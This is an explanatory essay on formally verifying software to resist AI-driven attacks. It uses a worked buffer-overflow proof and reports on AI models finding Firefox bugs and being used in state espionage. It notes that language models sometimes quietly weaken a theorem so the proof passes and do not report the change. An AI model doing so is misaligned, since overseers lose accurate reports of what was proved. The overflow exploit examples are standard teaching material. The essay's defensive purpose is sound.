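# Verifiable software as a defence against AI-enabled attacks

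## What does it mean for software to be verifiable?

Software is verifiable when people other than its makers can check, with a reasonable amount of time and money, that it has the properties its users rely on. These properties range from modest ones, such as never crashing, to demanding ones, such as ensuring that only the recipient can read a message. The strongest evidence that a program has a property is a mathematical proof that holds for every input the program could receive. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1970s, mostly for small programs whose failure would be very damaging, such as the core of an operating system or the code that encrypts network traffic.

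Interest in verifiable software has widened because AI systems have become good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The usual defence is to find and patch flaws one at a time, ideally before an attacker finds them, which becomes harder as the search takes attackers less effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, describes the standard defences as no longer sufficient and proposes proof as the remedy. Anthropic sells the models that would write the proofs, but other companies are also pursuing this approach. In *Cyber Defence*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz names several start-ups that are building AI systems to do in hours or days verification work that takes human experts years.

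### From source code to exploit

Programmers write human-readable source code in a language such as C or Rust. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Most users receive only the binary. A proof about the source code applies to that binary only if the compiler translated the code faithfully, and users cannot easily tell which source code a binary came from.

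A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, are of no use to an attacker and so are not vulnerabilities.

Suppose a program displays pictures, and each picture file begins with the length of the picture's title, followed by the title itself. The program reads the length and copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space in memory. An attacker makes a file whose title is 200 bytes long. The C language does not check that the title fits, so the last 136 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of the next instruction to run, the attacker can choose what the program does next. The vulnerability is the missing length check, and the exploit is the crafted file. Modern operating systems make it harder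 to take control this way, but skilled attackers can sometimes get around their protections.

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. The picture viewer is not memory-safe, but one added line (reject the file if the length exceeds 64) would fix this particular vulnerability. Other vulnerabilities don't involve invalid memory access. For example, a web shop may handle its memory perfectly and still show a customer somebody else's invoice when she changes a digit in the address bar.

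### Tests, fuzzing and proofs

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing it shows that the program was right on that input. Fuzzing runs the program on very many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Anybody can rerun an input that causes a failure, but if the fuzzer finds none, the program could still fail on inputs it never tried. Edsger Dijkstra's maxim that "testing can show the presence of bugs, not their absence," which an article published by USENIX quotes, applies to both methods.

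*A foundation for high-assurance solutions*, a guide from Galois, a company that does verification work, gives an example from a nuclear reactor. A function takes a temperature and returns "true" if it is below 2200. A tester would try 2200 and a few values on either side of it. Someone who wants a proof instead attaches a contract to the function that requires the result to be true for every temperature below 2200 and false for every temperature of 2200 or more. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for all integers.

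The proof isn't strictly necessary for this function, because a 32-bit integer has only 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. A function with two 64-bit arguments has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each running a billion tests a second, would need several hundred times the age of the universe to try them all. Those inputs are only 128 bits long, whereas a one-megabyte picture file has eight million bits.

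The number of possible cases doesn't limit a proof, because a proof doesn't involve running them. Galois compares this with Pythagoras' theorem, where one general argument covers all right triangles without anyone having to measure them.

Fuzzers do better than purely random testing because many of them keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts of the program, but they still miss some flaws. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news item on Anthropic's proofs, mentions an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

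Fuzzing also depends on a visible sign of failure, such as a crash, so it can't detect a wrong answer unless somebody has written down the right one. *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic that gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs from the SQLite database and three libraries for images and compression. A logic bug violates a rule that the program should obey and that its code often leaves unstated. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired source code and counted a bug as found when the model submitted an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions behaved differently.

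| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when researchers also stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs by the model | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The sample is small, and stating the broken rule gives a strong hint about where to look. Memorization may also have helped, since some of the newer models in the study could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. Still, a written rule nearly doubled what code review found on the same bugs with the same model.

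### Verified of what, and given what

The written rule is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a specification for every input and state that the specification covers. It relates a program P to a specification under a set of assumptions A. In the simplest case the specification has two parts, a precondition Pre on the input and a postcondition Post on the result, and the theorem has this form:

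*Given A, for every input x: if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, P(x)) holds.*

In the reactor example, P is the one-line function. The contract has two such clauses. One has the precondition "below 2200" and the postcondition "the result is true", and the other has the precondition "not below 2200" and the postcondition "the result is false". A includes the assumption that the compiler and the processor treat the less-than sign as mathematicians do. If the program, the contract or the assumptions change, the old proof no longer applies as it stands. "This software is verified" therefore leaves out which properties were proved and under what assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) wants people to speak of "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead, and to list what the proof assumes.

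The reactor contract shows why he is right to insist on this, because it sets no lower limit. A reading of −5,000 degrees, which only a broken sensor could produce, counts as valid, and the proof still succeeds because the code and the contract share the omission. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. No proof checker can determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the specification matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these questions, but the reactor contract supports their point.

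Security proofs also need assumptions about the attacker. CyBOK's *Formal Methods for Security*, a chapter of a reference work on cybersecurity, requires a precise description of the adversarial environment as well as of the system and its properties. For instance, if a proof assumes that attackers can send any message over the network but cannot open the case and probe the chip, it gives no protection against attackers with physical access to the chip.

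The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It usually includes the processor and the proof checker, and often the compiler and the operating system. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a flaw in a trusted base. A programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. He found a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as the picture viewer's, in the Lean runtime. Compiled Lean programs depend on this support code, but the proofs did not cover it. According to an extract reproduced by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code itself.

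### A ladder of guarantees

Specifications differ enormously in how much they demand. The picture viewer can serve again to show the range, from the cheapest guarantee upwards.

With type checking, each piece of data has a declared kind, and the compiler rejects a program that would use a picture's title as its width. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes type checking as a lightweight formal method that is standard in several programming languages and takes no special training. Millions of programmers get small proofs this way every day without thinking of them as proofs.

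Memory safety prevents the attack that uses the 200-byte title. Rust is a familiar example of a memory-safe language. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that it cannot show to be memory-safe, and adds run-time checks for errors such as out-of-range list positions. Programmers can exempt marked passages from these rules. A memory-safe viewer may still crash when a run-time check fails, which is a nuisance on a desktop but can let an attacker cause outages at will on a server.

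A proof can establish that a program does not crash. In 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude write such proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds in data, across 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, in these proofs, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program can meet this standard and still produce the wrong output, as an image viewer would if it turned every photograph into a grey square.

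Functional correctness rules out the grey square, because the program must compute what its specification prescribes. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus describe it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

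Even functionally correct software can leak secrets. For example, a program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch is functionally correct, because it returns the right answer for every input. But it takes slightly longer for each correct letter, so an attacker who can measure the time can guess the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while blind guessing could take 26^8, or about 209 billion. To rule out the leak, the specification must require that any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to the attacker.

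Confidentiality is one of these demanding security properties. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs of it for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to a Punjabi-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026), the proofs cover both the design and the code that runs on the device, and one of the proven properties is that messages sent before and after a temporary compromise of the device stay protected.

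The ladder is only a rough ordering. A proof of functional correctness for C code normally has to establish memory safety too, because a stray write could alter any of the program's data. But a proof about a protocol's design may establish confidentiality even if the program that implements the design crashes often.

### Who can check, and at what cost

A manufacturer could prove the software in its door locks correct and publish nothing. The software would be formally verified, and its buyers would have no way to check it. The reverse also happens. Somebody publishes a short function that takes a 16-bit number, with a table of the right answers and no proof whatever. Anyone can run all 65,536 inputs before the kettle boils. (They may discover that the function is wrong. To be checkable and to pass the check are different things.)

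To verify most real programs, outsiders need a specification they can read, access to the code and its proofs, and checks they can repeat. They also need evidence that the program on a given machine is the one the proof is about. They can get some of this evidence by rebuilding the binary from source and by using hardware-backed reports of what is running.

Repeatable checks are the easiest of these to arrange. Galois and Amazon's cloud division, for example, set up s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, so that each change to the code reruns the proofs. Even very long proofs can be checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an Anthropic researcher announced in November 2026 consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read that much, but the non-profit that develops Lean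 ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day.

This partly answers an old objection. In the 1970s, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs would never play the part that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a result as they read it, teach it and reuse it, and the paper argued that nobody would do the same for a long and dull proof about a payroll system. A small, well-examined proof checker now does one part of that work, which is following each step. But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that specifications are complex and programs keep changing, and a proof checker removes neither difficulty. A specification for a web browser would be a very long document that somebody would have to read, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is one sentence in terms that mathematicians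 have used for over a century.

Keles makes this last point most forcefully. A reader can confirm a bug report by running one input, whereas a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake in any definition it relies on can make it meaningless. He concludes that humans can verify testing in a way that they mostly can't verify formal verification. This is fair for bug reports but less fair as a comparison of the two methods, because a tester's report of finding no memory errors gives users little assurance that the program has none. Keles favours reducing what people must take on trust, for instance by proving properties of the binary directly, so that they no longer have to trust the compiler.

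### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Informally, the theorem states that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The reasoning is short enough to sketch for memory safety. Suppose the perfect tool existed. Take any program Q and wrap it in a new program, which first simulates Q inside a safe area and then, if Q ever finishes, deliberately writes outside its own memory. The new program violates memory safety exactly when Q finishes. So the tool's verdict on the new program would settle whether Q finishes, for any Q at all, and Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. (Strictly, both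 results concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but a single kilobyte already allows 2^8192 of them, so the loophole is useless in practice.)

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove a particular program safe. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, however hard the proof was to find. A tool can also allow errors of one kind to avoid errors of the other. Type checkers reject some harmless programs so that no badly typed one gets through, while bug-finding tools often miss some flaws to spare programmers false alarms.

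Programmers can write code in a way that makes it easier for a cautious tool to verify. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs called eBPF programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a built-in verifier first analyses each one and rejects any it cannot show to be safe. People who write eBPF programs therefore learn to give every loop an obvious limit and to check every length before they use it. The verifier is part of the trusted base, but it is also ordinary software that can contain bugs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in both the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler.

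## How is a program proved correct?

Suppose a program keeps a message in a buffer, a stretch of memory *size* bytes long, and lets other programs request part of it. Each request gives a starting position, *offset* (counted from 0), and a number of bytes, *len*. The memory beyond the buffer may hold passwords or keys, so the programmer adds a check that allows the copy only if *offset* + *len* ≤ *size*.

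All three values are 32-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. When a sum exceeds that maximum, the processor starts again from 0. Suppose an attacker asks for 32 bytes from position 4,294,967,280 of a 64-byte buffer. The true sum is 4,294,967,312, but the processor computes 16. Since 16 ≤ 64, the request passes the check, and the program reads memory outside the buffer.

Tests with ordinary values never trigger the flaw, because adding two numbers below two billion can't cause an overflow. A fuzzer that picked both numbers at random for this buffer would trigger it about once in 66 million tries. Trying to prove the code correct reveals the flaw almost immediately.

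### The buffer check as a theorem

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation that most program proofs still rely on. In its modern form, a Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

The check takes this form if it stores its result in a variable, ok, and the copy goes ahead only if ok is true. Here ⊕ means the processor's 32-bit addition, and + means ordinary addition, which has no upper limit.

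- **P:** offset, len and size are whole numbers from 0 to 2^32 − 1, and the buffer is size bytes long.
- **C:** ok := (offset ⊕ len ≤ size)
- **Q:** if ok is true, then offset + len ≤ size.

The copy reads positions offset to offset + len − 1, and the buffer's last position is size − 1, so the whole copy stays inside the buffer if Q holds. Q has to use ordinary addition because it describes the bytes' actual positions.

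Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. Whatever should be true of ok after the assignment must already be true of the expression on the right before it. Putting that expression in place of ok in Q gives:

*If offset ⊕ len ≤ size, then offset + len ≤ size.*

This is a verification condition, a mathematical statement that contains no program code. If it holds for all values that P allows, the triple is true. For a longer program, a tool starts from Q at the last line and works back to the first in the same way.

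If the true sum is below 2^32, the two kinds of addition give the same result, so there is nothing to prove. If the true sum is 2^32 or more, it exceeds every possible size, so the conclusion is false, and the condition can hold only if the check refuses the request. But the check compares size with the true sum minus 2^32, which may be small enough to pass. The proof therefore fails, and any numbers that make it fail, such as the attacker's, are an exploit.

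The repaired check avoids the addition. It accepts a request if len ≤ size and offset ≤ size − len. The new verification condition is:

*If len ≤ size and offset ≤ size − len, then offset + len ≤ size.*

Because len ≤ size, the subtraction can't go below zero, so the processor's result is the true difference. Adding len to both sides of the second inequality gives offset + len ≤ size, which completes the proof for all 2^96 combinations of values. Without the first inequality, the processor would compute 64 − 65 as 4,294,967,295 for a request for 65 bytes of a 64-byte buffer, and every offset would pass.

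A check that refused every request would also satisfy Q. To exclude it, Q can be strengthened to "ok is true if and only if offset + len ≤ size". The repaired check meets this stricter condition too, because any request that fits inside the buffer passes both halves of the check.

The proof also depends on what the processor does when a number gets too big. Hoare described three possibilities. If the program halts at an overflow, the original check is safe because the copy never happens. If the sum stays at the largest possible number, the check fails only when the buffer size is exactly that number. If the sum wraps around, as unsigned numbers do in C, the attack works. The repaired check never overflows, so its proof holds in all three cases.

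### Loops and invariants

The copy itself is a loop. A counter i starts at 0, and while i < len, the program copies the byte at offset + i and adds 1 to i. A proof can't follow the loop pass by pass, because len may be in the billions. It uses an invariant instead, a condition that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i is at least 0 and offset + len ≤ size. Together with the test i < len, it puts offset + i below size, so every read is inside the buffer. (Full memory safety also requires enough room at the destination, which needs a similar argument.)

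Most loops take more thought. Hoare's own example divides x by y by repeated subtraction:

*r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)*

When the program divides 17 by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass preserves it, because r decreases by y and y × q increases by y. The loop stops when its test fails, so at that point r < y. Together with the invariant, this means q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

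The hard part is finding a condition that stays true after every pass and is strong enough to prove the result. The condition r ≤ x stays true but gives no information about the quotient. The condition q ≤ x also stays true if y is at least 1, but it is too weak to prove by itself. If x = 17, a proof that assumes only q ≤ x must allow for a pass that starts with q = 17 and r = 12 and ends with q = 18, which makes the condition false. The program never reaches that starting state, but the proof needs a stronger invariant to rule it out.

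It is also easy to leave a necessary condition out of an invariant. A loop in UCSB's lecture slides *Hoare's Axiomatic Semantics* computes the factorial N! by counting X up to N and keeping the running product in Y. Its invariant is "Y = X! and X ≤ N". Without "X ≤ N", the proof can't rule out that X overshot N. Larger programs need invariants about whole data structures, for example that every free block of memory appears on exactly one list. No tool can find and confirm a suitable invariant for every correct program, because of the limits that Rice's theorem describes.

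Hoare's division program never finishes if y is 0, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. The triple is still true, because it only covers runs that finish. Alan Turing had dealt with this problem in a 1949 talk, which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?* Turing asked the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. In the division program, r decreases on every pass if y is at least 1, and it can't fall below zero, so the loop must end.

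### Tools that do the proving

Hoare wrote out the proof of his division program in twelve lines and called it excessively tedious. Several kinds of tools now do much of this work.

A **model checker** takes a property, such as "two trains are never on the same section of track", and a description of a system with a limited number of states. It explores every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the tool produces the sequence of steps that leads to the failure, which engineers can replay. Engineers don't have to supply invariants. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and an eleventh makes it a hundred billion. To handle this, some tools represent huge sets of states by a single formula, and others explore only a fixed number of steps and may miss a failure that takes longer. If engineers wrote the description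 by hand, they still have to show that the real program matches it.

Dafny, Verus and SPARK instead work on **annotated code**. Dafny is its own programming language, Verus works on Rust, and SPARK is based on Ada. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool derives the verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether certain logical and arithmetic formulas can be satisfied. For the buffer, the solver searches for values that pass the check but put the copy out of bounds. It finds some with the original check, but reports that there are none with the repaired check, which completes the proof for the repaired code.

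Solvers handle arithmetic of this kind well. They are less dependable when a formula multiplies unknowns or includes a condition on every element of a collection. The solver may then run out of time, and the programmer has to work out whether the code is wrong, an invariant is missing or the solver needs a hint. A harmless edit can also break a proof that used to pass. The solver, a large program, is part of the trusted base unless it produces a proof that another tool can check.

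A **proof assistant** such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle can express almost any mathematical statement, including claims about secrecy that compare two runs of a program. The author supplies definitions, a theorem and a proof. In Lean, the arithmetic behind the repaired check looks like this:

```
theorem in_bounds (offset len size : Nat)
    (h1 : len ≤ size) (h2 : offset ≤ size - len) :
    offset + len ≤ size := by omega
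```

Nearly all of this is the statement of the theorem. The word "omega" calls a routine that finds proofs about simple whole-number arithmetic. No routine is enough for harder theorems, so the author must break the argument into steps small enough for the available routines to prove. This takes expertise and a lot of time, though AI models now do part of the work.

### From a model to the binary

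For a large system, people usually divide the proof into layers. The top layer is an abstract model. For the buffer, it could be a list of bytes with one rule: a request for bytes returns them if they are all in the list, and returns an error otherwise. The model has no memory addresses or 32-bit numbers, so it is much easier to read and reason about than the code.

A program refines a model if the model allows everything the program can do. To prove this, the author first defines when the two are in matching states, for instance when the buffer in memory contains the same bytes as the list. The author then shows that whenever the program takes a step from a matching state, the model can move in a way that keeps them matched. The match is an invariant across the program and the model. The original check breaks it, because the model responds to the attacker's request with an error, while the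 program returns 32 bytes of somebody else's memory.

Refinement proofs can be chained. If the binary refines the source code and the source code refines the model, then the binary refines the model. Two main methods link the source code to the binary. The first is to prove that the compiler preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates, as the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did in Rocq. The second is to use tools to compare the compiled program with its source code, as the seL4 researchers did for their kernel. Hoare wrote in 1969 that if the program, compiler and hardware were all proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

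If a program refines a model, anything that never happens in the model, such as a read outside the buffer, never happens in the program either. Refinement doesn't always preserve secrecy, however. For example, a model might let a server choose any number as a session number. A server that uses the customer's PIN refines this model, because the PIN is a number, but it reveals the PIN to anyone who sees the session number. Proofs of secrecy therefore need a stronger link than refinement between the model and the program.

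### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

Each line of Hoare's twelve-line proof has a stated justification. Line 12, for example, follows from lines 5 and 11 by the rule for running two pieces of code one after the other. To check it, a reader looks up those two lines and confirms that they have the form the rule requires. This takes no understanding of division, so a program can do it. A proof checker checks proofs of any length this way and rejects the whole proof if a single step fails.

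The checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, or how. If omega or an AI model produced a faulty argument, Lean's checker would reject it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, with occasional hints from a researcher who wrote none of the proof code. A proof checker can be small because it contains only the rules of logic and leaves the search for proofs to other programs. The smallest are a few hundred lines long, so experts can study them closely, although bugs have been found in some proof checkers.

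The author can still prove the wrong theorem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes weaken a statement to make it easier to prove, without reporting the change. Somebody therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and check that the author has not added an axiom just to make the proof easier. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on. For the buffer, that means reading a few lines, however long the proof is.

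### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

De Millo and colleagues would not have accepted this in 1979. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They argued that believing a proof nobody had read would be blind faith. They pointed out that mathematicians find each other's mistakes by reading. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They also expected that the message for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

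That last prediction was wrong, as seL4 and CompCert show. The argument about reading also drew quick replies. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote two from 1979. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport didn't believe that the correctness of a theorem should be decided "by a general election". W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same comparison for AI-written code that comes with a proof. If anything, a proof checker deserves more trust than most compilers, because it is far smaller and has a much simpler job.

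Mathematicians have since run into the limits of checking proofs by reading them. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Asperti and colleagues recount that the reviewers worked on it for three years and came to believe it was correct, but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check the proof with proof assistants, and the project succeeded in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already used Rocq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe had given a faulty proof.

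Asperti and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a proof: to establish that a statement is true and to explain why. A proof checker serves only the first. An engineer who has to change a verified program may get little help from 20,000 lines of proof that no human wrote or read. Hoare expected specifications and invariants to serve as documentation, and good ones can supply some of the missing explanation, but only if somebody writes them with readers in mind.

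De Millo and colleagues also worried about overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic. Overconfidence is a real danger because something in the trusted base can always fail.

Their most lasting point is that no proof can compare the specification with what people wanted. Maurer agreed that this comparison remains informal and that the formal proof is worthless without it. De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is valuable only if the specification and the program come from independent sources, whereas in practice people adjust each to fit the other. In the buffer example, when the proof of the original check fails, its author can add "offset + len is less than 2^32" to the precondition P.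 The proof then succeeds and any proof checker will accept it, but the attack still works because an attacker can supply values that violate the precondition.

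## How could verified software limit attacks by AI systems?

The original buffer check fails only on particular inputs, so an attacker has to find one. In most software, this search used to be slow and require rare skills, which gave defenders some time. AI systems now do much of this searching for both attackers and defenders.

### What AI systems can find and exploit

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a fairly simple procedure that Mozilla engineers used to find bugs in the Firefox browser. They told a model that a certain part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The model could run its tests, so it could discard any suspected bug that the tests didn't confirm. Many copies worked at once, each on its own file. Earlier experiments, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, had produced too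 many false alarms to be practical.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its April 2026 releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the bugs that AI models found had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, despite heavy fuzzing. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla was improving its procedure during the same months, so the rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the model alone.

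Mozilla assigns a high rating based on symptoms such as a memory error and generally doesn't test whether an attacker could use the bug, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has an exploit. Firefox also runs each website's code in a sandbox, a confined process with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to escape it and take over the browser.

There is other evidence that AI systems can turn bugs into attacks. Mythos built a working exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Techzine reports that the exploit would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that users couldn't tell from the real one. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that Mythos can carry out multi-stage network attacks without human help.

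Criminals and governments have started to use such models too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* mentions attackers who used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico. NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* puts the cost of some AI-powered attacks below a dollar.

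Anthropic (2026) publishes the largest public count of flaws found by AI, on a dashboard that tracks what its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed cases include duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the share that is new and worth fixing is lower than 94%. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked before they were reported.

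The dashboard also shows what kinds of flaws these are. It lists 95 entries from the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 65 of them are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside a permitted area or uses memory it has already released. The other 30 are mostly logic errors, such as letting an attacker bypass a login or accepting a forged certificate. Memory errors may be overrepresented, because tools can confirm them automatically and many of the listed projects are written in C or C++.

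In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and releases the details when the disclosure period ends. Outsiders can then check those records, but the records don't establish how Mythos compares with other models. If Schneier is right about the other models, defenders are worse off, because restricting access to Mythos alone would do little to keep the capability from attackers.

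### Why a proof holds against better attackers

An attacker who sends data to a verified program chooses its input. The program's correctness theorem covers every input that meets the precondition, whether a novice chose it or an AI system found it after a month of search.

A verified program leaves an attacker few options. The attacker can make one of the proof's assumptions false, for instance by exploiting a fault in the processor, or supply an input that violates the precondition, if nothing rejects it. The attacker can also do harm that the postcondition permits, or attack something other than the verified program. With the repaired buffer check, an AI system could try all 2^96 combinations of values without reading a byte outside the buffer, so it would have a better chance of success if it looked for an administrator's password.

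Unlike a proof, evidence from testing can lose its force when a stronger model comes out, because a better search may succeed where an earlier one found nothing. In Firefox, for example, models found bugs in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

A theorem proved about a program stays true however skilled the attacker is, but a stronger model may be better at finding a false assumption or a gap in the specification. The attacker's skill therefore still affects the security of the whole system.

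Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, makes a stronger claim: a specification can exclude attacks that its authors never thought of. Consider an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification requires only that every output is positive, and doesn't mention attackers at all. Chlipala's reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose some input let an attacker run any code he liked inside the service.
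2. He could then make the service output zero.
3. That would violate the specification.
4. But the proof shows that no input leads to a violation, so no such input exists.

The argument holds as long as an attacker who had control could produce a zero, even if he doesn't want to. It therefore applies to any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do, and it covers methods of taking control that nobody has invented yet. Defenders otherwise have to anticipate each method, and attackers have repeatedly found new ones.

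The argument rules out only attacks that would let the attacker violate the specification. If the specification requires only that a service output a positive number, an attacker could replace a correct sum with another positive number without violating it. In a larger system, if a second program replaces any output that isn't a positive number with a one, the whole system meets the specification even if an attacker has taken over the service. Chlipala's answer is that either the component didn't matter to the specification, or an attacker who controls it can violate the specification. That is right, but it means that people must specify everything that matters, including that secrets must not leak through timing.

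The proof must also cover the level at which the attack takes place. If it models memory as a set of named variables, it rules out overwriting the program's instructions even when this is possible on the real machine. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) therefore recommends proofs that include both software and hardware, and gives Spectre and Meltdown as examples of what can otherwise go wrong. These attacks, made public in 2018, exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, and let programs read data that should have been out of reach. A joint proof also helps catch mistakes in the description of the processor's instructions. If the proofs about the program and the processor use the same description, a mistake in it should make one of them fail.

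### Closing the doors

Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook have used such proofs on large projects. At DARPA, the US defence research agency, Fisher led HACMS, a programme to protect military vehicles from hackers. Cook leads work on automated proof at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, they argue for less ambitious goals than the phrase "provably secure" suggests.

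Fisher says that AI helps attackers of every skill level at every stage of an attack. She compares today's software to a house with its doors and windows open, and says the immediate goal is to close and lock them. She adds that nobody wants a house that is impossible to break into, because an owner who lost the keys would have to buy a new one.

Cook wants to prove particular properties of a system rather than specify everything it does. A cloud company might require that its programs never write passwords to a log, that stored data is always encrypted, and that certain data never leaves a region. Programmers or AI models can then write the code however they like within those limits. Cook also thinks engineers can learn from each attack by writing down a property that would have prevented it and proving that their code has that property. This can exclude every flaw with the same effect,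 while a patch removes only one.

*A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), published on the Amazon chief technology officer's blog, All Things Distributed, lists what Cook's team has proved correct in the past decade: the AWS authorization engine, its cryptographic code and its virtualization layer, which keeps customers' machines apart. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Cook says that verification eliminates a structural risk because it proves that "no such risk can exist". This claim is too strong if it refers to the whole system. Cook is more careful in the earlier interview, where he points out that every proof assumes something, if only that the laws of physics will continue to hold.

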